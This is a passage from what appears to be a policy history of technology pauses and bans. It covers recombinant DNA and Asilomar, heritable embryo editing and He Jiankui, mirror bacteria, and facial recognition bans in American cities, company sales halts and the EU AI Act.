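Campaigners lost on patents, which the regulation allows, and on food labels. The loss of food labels matters more for any future boycott. Laboratories often cannot tell a small edit from a natural mutation, so even a strict labelling law would have been hard to enforce, especially on imports. Food companies that want to avoid edited plants will have to rely on seed labels, a public database and their suppliers' records. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's non-GM food sector, objects that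 this creates large obstacles for organic and non-GM producers.

Slovakia has asked the Court of Justice to review the regulation, and German organic plant breeders have brought a case in the EU's General Court, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Unless one of these cases succeeds, food from category 1 plants can go on sale in the EU without a GM label from July 2028.

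## Gene editing

Unlike most opponents of GM crops, the scientists who asked their field to stop some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had invented the technique, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The experiments resumed within a year, under rules these scientists had largely written. Since 2015 most of the field has also agreed not to start pregnancies with gene-edited human embryos. The scientist He Jiankui broke that agreement in 2018, and several companies now hope to end it.

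### The Berg letter

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the experiment in case the bacteria escaped and spread a cancer-causing gene. Berg at first saw no real danger. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Mertz herself told Berg she would not go ahead, partly because she had doubts about genetic engineering in general.

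Others soon took up the technique. In the summer of 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone frog DNA in *E. coli*. Their experiment was less worrying than the one Mertz gave up, because it used frog DNA rather than a tumour virus. But Cohen and Boyer got the patents on the method, and Mertz left for England to work on something else.

Cohen and Boyer had also given *E. coli* new genes for resisting an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or a new ability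 to make toxins, and to put off linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The moratorium was narrow. The signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before adding other animal DNA to bacteria, and did not object to the rest of the field's work. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the halt might mean losing some worthwhile experiments. The halt would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. To help with this, the signatories requested an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

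Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Full compliance is hard to confirm, but few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and the heads of several had signed the letter.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists attended, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Nobody could find out how dangerous the new organisms were without making some. *Trust in Science* quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, on the "concentric circles of ignorance" around the subject.

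Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference decided to let most recombinant DNA experiments go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk, and to adjust the barriers as they learned more. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment.

| Level | Meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
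| Minimal | Hazards that researchers could assess accurately and expected to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to spread differently or cause worse disease | No pipetting by mouth, staff access only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms with a significant potential to cause disease or ecological harm | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
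| High | Organisms that could do severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The most important barriers were biological. Researchers would use bacterial strains that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would be much less dangerous. The participants still kept some experiments on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

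In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on these recommendations. They set levels of containment for laboratories, from P1 to P4, and for bacteria, from EK1 to EK3. On average, only one EK2 bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded the vast majority of American research on recombinant DNA, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Private companies did not have to follow them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes the work of European scientists' own advisory committee from 1975 to 1980.

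Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not trust the NIH's rules. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and some of its biologists objected. After hearings in June and July 1976, the city council halted the riskier research for about six months and appointed a citizens' review board, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts. The board recommended letting the work proceed with a few extra safeguards, and the council made those safeguards law in early 1977. Ann Arbor, Michigan, had tried to regulate the research earlier, but *Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that Cambridge had a lasting influence by treating laboratory hazards as a matter of urban public health.

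Some of the work moved away. During the halt, the biologist Lydia Villa-Komaroff took her experiments from Cambridge to Cold Spring Harbor in New York. In 1978 she and other members of a Harvard team went to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the NIH required P4 containment for that work. But Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so its early local law did not drive the industry out. The law may even have helped, because companies knew what to expect.

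Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate recombinant DNA, some of which would have covered companies too. Scientists lobbied against them, new evidence suggested the hazards were smaller than many had feared, and none became law. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria in 1982. The pause delayed some experiments by about seven months and the strictest rules delayed others by a few years, so the deployment effect was small. The governance effect was much larger, because the guidelines gave the NIH a review system it could tighten or loosen as evidence came in.

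### Did the scientists keep too much control?

Berg thought the pause had made the research safer and won the public's trust. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, he advised scientists facing similar problems to work with the public on rules before companies dominated the field. Some participants were less proud of the pause, including Watson, who had signed the letter but later called it a mistake because the feared organisms never appeared.

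Other critics think the scientists' caution was too narrow. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the organisers reduced a public question to laboratory safety, which they knew best, and left the public to defer to them. The organisers explicitly excluded biosecurity and ethics from the agenda, and nobody from the developing world attended. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

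The choice of guests at Asilomar may have helped keep weapons off the agenda. Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against the American biological weapons programme, was also a leading molecular biologist who had isolated one of the first enzymes that cut DNA. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* finds no sign that anyone invited him. A session on weapons might have made Western biologists more alert to what a government could do with their methods, though it would not have stopped the Soviet Union from building up Biopreparat.

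According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Americans in the early 1970s argued about whether scientists should ever re-engineer human beings, but after Asilomar they argued mainly about escaped microbes and who should regulate laboratories. Berg defended Asilomar's narrow agenda by saying that the scientists had only a few days and were more likely to agree about filters and bacterial strains than about the future of humanity.

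Money was also missing from the discussion. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew about the application. Stanford said a patent would help it control how people used the technology. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and points out that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the NIH guidelines during the race to clone insulin. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976.

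*CRISPR Democracy* goes further and interprets the long conflict over GM crops as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had closed. This is only partly convincing, because European shoppers turned against GM food mainly after mad cow disease and the arrival of unlabelled soya. A broader meeting in 1975 could hardly have settled an argument about products that were still twenty years away. The critics' argument about power is stronger. The researchers who called the pause also decided which dangers counted, helped write the rules and lobbied against laws that might have replaced those rules. Refusing probably increased their influence over the technology.

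### The 2015 summit and He Jiankui

CRISPR, which appeared in 2012, made human DNA much easier to edit. Edits to a patient's blood or liver cells end with that patient, but a child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. Scientists call this kind of embryo editing heritable editing.

In April 2015 Chinese researchers reported the first editing of human embryos. They used embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. The biologist David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, led the organisers. They supported laboratory research on embryos, but said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate.

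Few scientists disagreed, though some bodies were more open to editing than others. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials of germline editing might be acceptable one day for serious diseases, under strict conditions. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of ethics statements from around the world, found few other groups willing to go that far.

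In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and he wanted to disable CCR5, a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people. They were also medically unnecessary, because clinics can already wash sperm to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. Several American scientists had known of the plan and some had advised against it, but none had warned the public. A third edited child was born the following year.

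The announcement came just before a second international summit, in Hong Kong. Scientists there condemned the experiment, but *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers as also saying it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

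### The dispute over the word "moratorium"

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two of CRISPR's pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They proposed that countries promise to allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could permit a particular use if it announced its plans, spent about two years discussing them with others, and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

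Baltimore opposed the proposal even though he also thought heritable editing was premature. He and the other organisers had avoided the word "moratorium" in 2015 because it suggested firm rules that would be hard to change as the science improved. Jennifer Doudna, who had developed CRISPR with Charpentier, thought that scientists were already observing a moratorium in practice and that strict standards would be more useful. Others worried that a formal halt would lead researchers to work in secret.

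The two sides agreed on what scientists should do that year but disagreed about who should decide when to stop waiting. If the test is safety, a committee of experts can decide when editing has met it. The *Nature* proposal would have required governments to consult the public as well. This answered the old complaint that Asilomar had left the public out, but it also meant the wait could go on indefinitely.

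After the He affair, the American academies and the Royal Society convened a committee to define the scientific and medical requirements for clinical use, and the World Health Organization convened another with a broader remit on governance, Scientific American reported. No country formally adopted the five-year moratorium, but the organisers of the third international summit, held in London in 2023, again said the technology was not ready.

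### What the laws say

Legal options for making gene-edited babies are limited. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96 of them. The counts below come from *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, a statement by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group where two of the researchers work.

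| Policy | Heritable editing | Laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear, or no policy | 31 | 72 |

The survey showed that countries could agree on the subject, contrary to a common belief. But the count of 70 includes guidelines and codes of conduct as well as laws, so it makes the prohibitions look stronger than they are. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that most of the laws are older than gene editing and do not mention it. An earlier survey of 39 countries, cited in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, listed China among four that relied on guidelines. Heritable editing was not itself a crime in China until 2021, so prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally.

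Since late 2015, the US Congress has used a rider in its yearly spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Such trials need the agency's permission, so the rider works as a ban. It expires unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it less than two weeks later.

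### Companies and the research of 2026

In May 2025 two scientific societies for gene and cell therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members develop treatments for people who are already born, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against those treatments too. The groups warned that rich parents might buy genetic advantages for their descendants. They estimated that the research needed to understand the risks would take "much more than a decade", so a ten-year moratorium would probably have been too short.

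That August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie became the first person to publicly announce a company, Manhattan Project, intended to make edited babies. Tie told NPR (2025) that the company wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". Two other start-ups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Manhattan Project closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review.

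The companies' best argument concerns couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease. Other couples can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Such cases are rare. Undark cites an estimate of fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States, based on 19 diseases, and another of up to 200 couples in India who would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia. Sickle cell disease may affect thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa in the same way. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that the number could grow, because new gene therapies help patients live longer but do not stop them passing on their mutations.

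Some advocates of heritable editing are more interested in enhancement than in preventing disease. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a biotech founder, told the audience that heritable editing had no real benefit against disease and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, each very slightly, so nobody knows how to make babies smarter by editing their genes.

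In June 2026 researchers at Columbia University reported that they had made precise changes in human embryos with base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands, which can cause embryos to lose whole chromosomes. Base editing avoids that damage, according to Moran's *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes bioethicists' alarm at the prospect of engineered embryos. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, reported fears that others would rush ahead.

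Even with a more precise editing tool, doctors would not know whether they had edited every cell in an embryo. Edited embryos often end up as mosaics, with different DNA in different cells, and a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. This is one reason the American academies and the Royal Society found it hard in 2020 to imagine a reliable check before pregnancy. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, an embryo researcher who now works for a biotech company, told Undark that a well-funded team could probably solve the problem within a few years.

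By September 2026 Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells in New York, and hoped to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweighed the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). If it succeeds, the safety requirement in the 2015 statement will lose much of its force. The requirement for social consensus will remain, and there has been little progress towards meeting it. Ben Hurlbut, who studies the politics of science at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American rider has allowed more time for public discussion, but that scientists are becoming less interested in having it.

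Scientists must also choose whether to try to influence these companies by advising them. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon, thinks some people at the companies are naive about how hard it is to edit embryos ethically, yet she has become an adviser to Preventive. An adviser may persuade a company to begin with rare diseases and wait for better evidence. But her reputation also makes the company look more respectable, and she has no obvious power to stop it if it ignores her advice.

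### Why most scientists complied

Nobody has credibly announced the birth of another gene-edited child since the third was born in 2019. The pauses on recombinant DNA and heritable editing have held better than most of the bans in this history for three main reasons, and He Jiankui's experiment shows the limits of each.

In 1974 very few laboratories could make recombinant DNA, and their researchers all knew one another. By 2018 thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR. He Jiankui had no medical training, but he could hire embryologists and find a fertility clinic. A voluntary pause with thousands of potential violators will eventually fail even if nearly everyone keeps to it. The small number of laboratories is therefore a much better explanation for the Berg letter's success than for the restraint on editing embryos.

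Scientists also depend on public funders and journals. Control over funding gave the NIH its power in the 1970s, and American law still bars federal money for research that harms embryos. But He Jiankui took unpaid leave from his university and, according to Chinese investigators, raised the money himself. Journals refused to publish the experiment, but he released videos about it on YouTube and expected praise. The threat of losing recognition deters only scientists who believe it, and his imprisonment gave others more reason to believe it.

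Private investors weaken this dependence further. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has invested in Preventive, so it does not need a government grant. But companies still need tools, and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and other CRISPR technologies, forbids its commercial licensees to use them for heritable editing. This restriction could bind a company that would otherwise ignore the scientific consensus, at least in countries where the institute's patents apply.

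Waiting also did little harm to most people. Recombinant DNA researchers lost months, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can already test their embryos. Sperm washing could have given the twins in Shenzhen almost all the benefit they got from gene editing. But the few people most able to break a pause can lose a lot by waiting. He Jiankui stood to become famous by going first, and each month of waiting gave somebody else a chance to beat him. Start-ups face the same risk and also have investors to satisfy.

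Punishment and official disapproval have filled some of these gaps. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos for couples, but the health ministry called the plans premature and he did not go ahead. The next attempt may come from a place with weaker rules. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and Bootstrap Bio has discussed trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Berry has suggested that a well-funded team abroad could implant edited embryos within two years. Tie has pointed instead to American state laws that let patients try unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. States wrote those laws mainly for dying people, so they probably do not cover embryos.

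### Refusing to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knew how to make. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are left-handed and its DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules, some of which chemists can already make.

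The 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror infection, and most antibiotics would not work against it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much of the food around them, but they could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. If they spread, people, animals and plants might be vulnerable. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, a biologist in Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

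They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they were safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. The warning drew international attention, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes. A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, organised meetings about it, and in 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Some scientists now want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research, according to Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026).

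The research organisation RAND has gone furthest in treating mirror life as a problem for governments. Its report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) argues that waiting for harm before responding would be unsafe, because once one mirror organism existed, knowledge of how to make them would spread. It proposes that the United States work with allies and rivals to persuade everyone capable of making mirror life not to. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that mirror life could be created in 10 to 30 years.

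The conditions that helped the Berg letter apply even more strongly to mirror bacteria. Only a few specialised laboratories could get close to making one, and they would need years of funding. Nobody has a mirror bacterium to sell, and researchers can pursue most of the expected benefits, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, by making mirror molecules instead of living cells. Fame could still tempt someone to go first, as it did He Jiankui, but he could use a fertility clinic for the hard part, and no comparable service exists for making mirror bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making them as weapons, but not for peaceful research.

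Preventing mirror life is still proving difficult, Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Almost everyone agrees that a mirror organism should not be made, but researchers have to decide how much of the work leading up to one is acceptable. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins. It would make long mirror molecules for medicine much easier to produce, but it is also one of the main parts that a mirror bacterium would need.

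## Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in one image with the faces in a database and returns the closest matches. Police typically submit a still from a security camera and search mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures that a company has collected from the web. Facial recognition was already on sale to any police department when campaigners tried to stop it, whereas only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research when scientists paused it. Taliaferro (2025), in *Facing the Facts*, cites research showing that by 2016 about half of Americans lived in places where police used facial recognition.

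Opponents argue that the software makes mistakes, especially with some groups. A US government study in 2019 found that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to falsely match Asian and Black faces than white ones. Opponents also argue that error-free software would be worse, because a government could use it to track anyone. A city that bans the software only because of its errors has little reason to keep the ban once accuracy improves.

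Cities and states have stopped their police from using facial recognition, three large American companies have stopped selling it to police, and the European Union has banned some uses of it.

### The city bans of 2019 to 2021

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June and Oakland in July, and four more cities had joined them by the end of that year, according to Vice. The total reached about 18 by the end of 2020, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. Five more places passed bans in 2021, but none did in 2022 or the first half of 2023.

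Many of the 2020 bans came after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd that May. In June the New York Times reported on a Black man in Detroit whose wrongful arrest was the first known to be linked to the software. Austin, Texas, banned facial recognition the same month, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Campaigners there had discussed many of these reforms for years, and the protests over Floyd's murder suddenly made them possible.

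A typical ordinance forbids city employees to buy or use the software, and some also forbid them to use information obtained with it. Most don't restrict businesses, residents or other government agencies. The laws proved difficult to draft. San Francisco had to amend its ordinance within months because it had accidentally outlawed the face-unlocking feature on city employees' iPhones.

The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said police could still get results from somebody else's software. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government body runs. City council member Ricky Burgess voted for the ban but told his colleagues that it was "simply for window dressing", because police were already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania.

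People also disagreed about what the ordinances meant. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, thought officers could use facial recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had campaigned for such bans, replied that Northampton's law forbade the city to spend any staff time on the technology and made no exceptions.

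Portland, Oregon, passed the broadest ban. In September 2020 it prohibited the police and private businesses open to the public, such as shops and restaurants, from using facial recognition unless another law required them to. Business groups asked for exemptions for banks, hotels, airlines and amusement parks, but did not get them.

### Reversals, and the rules that replaced bans

Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and dropped the ban a year later. New Orleans repealed its ban in July 2022. Homicide reports there had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and the police superintendent said officers needed technology to solve the crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Government tests had also found that the software was becoming more accurate, which weakened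 objections based on its errors.

Virginia's new law still restricted the police. They could use only software that had scored at least 98% in a government accuracy test and performed similarly across demographic groups. They could not use it for live surveillance or rely on a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared the accuracy requirement to checking that a gun isn't racist, when "the real problem is the person holding it".

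Industry lobbyists had little say in Virginia's original ban but came prepared the following year. Lashrecse Aird, the former legislator who had led the effort to pass the ban, said companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans elsewhere. If she is right, the threat of more bans made suppliers accept rules they might otherwise have fought.

States kept adopting limits on police use of facial recognition after cities stopped passing bans. In 2019 five states had limits, which applied only to body cameras. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 15 states with limits by the end of 2024. Six allowed searches only for serious crimes, and five required the authorities to tell defendants about the searches. Montana and Utah became the first to require a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies. Seven states barred police from arresting someone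 solely because of a match, but this protection is weak because the match can still be most of the evidence.

California banned facial recognition on police body cameras for three years from January 2020 and did not replace the ban when it expired in 2023. State senators had insisted on an end date, which effectively gave the police a veto over renewal. By the time the ban expired, shoplifting and robberies dominated the news, and campaigners could not win a new vote.

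Critics of bans think rules were always the better approach. The Washington technology think tank ITIF (2020) argued that lawmakers could set standards for accuracy and openness, and that software that saved officers time might let cities hire fewer of them. Supporters of bans reply that police often hide their searches, so nobody can tell whether they are following the rules. This secrecy also makes bans hard to enforce.

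### Did local police use it less?

Police in San Francisco and Austin asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them, as MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post. San Francisco's police admitted to at least five such requests since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. A spokesman said the requests had broken the ordinance, but the city did not penalize the department.

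Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, and had explicitly asked for at least six of them. Austin's ban covered information from facial recognition as well as the software itself, so the council had already tried to close this loophole. Some of the searches seem to have produced matches. At least two of the men identified were awaiting trial when the story appeared, and one of them says he is innocent.

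These numbers are minimums, because San Francisco's police reported their own violations and the Austin figure comes from documents about a single suburb. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, also said that officers often sent other departments a suspect's photo without asking for a search, knowing that somebody might run one anyway. The police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

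The recorded searches are still informative when compared with those in cities that allowed the technology.

| City and rules at the time | Period | Recorded searches | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, ban | 2019–2023 | at least 5 | No matches |
| Austin, ban | May 2022–January 2024 | at least 13 | Some apparent matches |
| New Orleans, after repeal | October 2022–July 2023 | 13 | 5 possible matches, 2 of them bad; no arrests |
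| Detroit, violent crimes and home invasions only | 2020 | 115 | Possible matches in 60% |
| Detroit, stricter rules | 2025 | 9 | 1 lead |

Austin's recorded searches averaged about eight a year. Its officers would have had to hide more than 90% of their searches to match Detroit's total for 2020, even though Detroit is the smaller city. That is possible but unlikely, so Austin's ban probably kept use well below what an unrestricted department of its size might have reached. It is harder to say how much existing use the bans ended. San Francisco's police said in 2019 that they were not using the technology. Boston's police said the same, but the ACLU later obtained records showing that Boston detectives had used it many times.

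Detroit police reduced their facial recognition searches by 91% between 2023 and 2025 without a ban. Robert Williams, the first person known to have been wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition match, sued the city with the ACLU's help and reached a settlement in 2024. Under its terms, police may no longer put someone in a line-up because of a match unless independent evidence also links that person to the crime. The department told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that the new rules had led to the decrease. Detroit police can also ask the Michigan State Police to run searches, but say they include those in their monthly reports.

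Outsiders can follow the change in Detroit because a civilian board has required regular reports on the searches since 2019. San Francisco's annual surveillance report revealed the five forbidden requests. Without a reporting requirement, violations of a ban would have been harder to detect.

Official counts can be misleading, as they were in New Orleans. After the repeal, the city's rules limited searches to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners to check the results. The police ran the 13 searches in the table under those rules. From 2023, however, officers also received live alerts through a phone app from Project NOLA, a non-profit with about 200 facial recognition cameras on private property. Each alert gave the location where a camera had detected somebody on a wanted list.

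Project NOLA's alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, while the official searches produced none in their first nine months. The alerts bypassed the city's safeguards, which were written for searches by the police. The police department suspended the alerts in 2025, shortly before the Washington Post reported on the network, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025). Supporters credit the cameras with helping to reduce crime. Officials used the network after a New Year attack that killed 14 people and after ten men escaped from the city jail.

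Police can also avoid the legal definition of facial recognition by using other tracking tools. Track, a tool from the company Veritone, follows people by their build, hair, clothes and accessories. Most laws on facial recognition do not cover it because it does not use biometric data.

San Francisco has meanwhile become more willing to let its police use other kinds of surveillance. In March 2024, voters allowed officers to try new tools for up to a year before getting approval. *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) traces this change.

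### When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling

Three companies announced their refusals within four days in June 2020. On June 8, IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition software. On June 10, Amazon announced a one-year halt on police use of its Rekognition software. On June 11, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

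The companies were responding to the protests, but researchers and campaigners had been criticising their products for two years. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software that guesses a person's gender, including products from IBM and Microsoft. One product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Some later accounts mistakenly suggest that the study tested whether software could identify people. The ACLU did test identification, and reported in 2018 that Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots.

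Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in May 2021. The halt applies only when police departments compare faces in criminal investigations, so they may still use Rekognition to look for missing people. Congress has not passed the national law that Microsoft set as its condition. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

IBM's 2020 promise was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company signed a contract worth about £55 million to develop a biometrics system for the British government, including a way for police to search for faces. IBM said the contract was consistent with its policy because the system was not general-purpose software. Campaigners who had praised the promise could reasonably feel misled.

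The three companies' refusals probably had little effect on how much police used facial recognition. Their share of the police market was already small, and Microsoft said it had no American police customers. Specialists such as Idemia, NEC, DataWorks Plus and Clearview AI continued to supply the police. Clearview, the most aggressive newcomer, searches billions of images taken from social media and other websites. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used it to run nearly a million searches.

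Replacing Amazon with Clearview may have made matters worse for the campaigners. Rekognition searched images that police departments supplied, usually their own mugshots, while Clearview's database includes people who have never been arrested. But there is no evidence that Amazon's halt caused Clearview's growth, and many departments were already trying Clearview before June 2020.

The companies' announcements may have helped campaigners mainly by making their concerns respectable. Legislators could now point out that even some manufacturers thought the technology needed a national law. Boston banned city use of facial recognition two weeks later, but campaigners had been working on that ban long before, and the companies' influence is hard to separate from that of the protests.

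Amazon still tried to influence how governments regulate facial recognition after it paused sales to the police. A few months into the pause, it spent $12,000 lobbying Portland over the city's proposed ban, the first time it had lobbied the city. Amazon still had an interest in what shops and other businesses could do with the technology.

### What Europe forbids

The EU's AI Act is binding in 27 countries. The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The best known bars police from using live facial recognition, or any other live biometric identification at a distance, in places open to the public.

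Article 5 permits police to use live facial recognition for three purposes:

- searching for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass its own law allowing such uses. Police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, and if they are refused they must stop and delete the results. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights and report each use to regulators.

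Article 5 also bans building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its database. It prohibits using AI to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, with a limited exception for sorting data that police have obtained lawfully. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions except for medical or safety reasons.

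Searching recorded footage after an event remains legal. The AI Act treats this use as high-risk, which brings extra duties, and police generally need approval for a targeted search. But they don't need approval to identify a suspect for the first time from evidence directly linked to a crime. American police mostly use the technology this way, so the searches that San Francisco and Austin banned would often be lawful in Europe.

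Since August 2025, regulators have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking Article 5. No regulator publicly announced such a fine in the ban's first year, partly because many governments were late in choosing the authorities that would enforce it. Under older privacy law, Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of more than €90 million between 2022 and 2024. Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it because it has no customers or offices there, and regulators have struggled to collect the fines.

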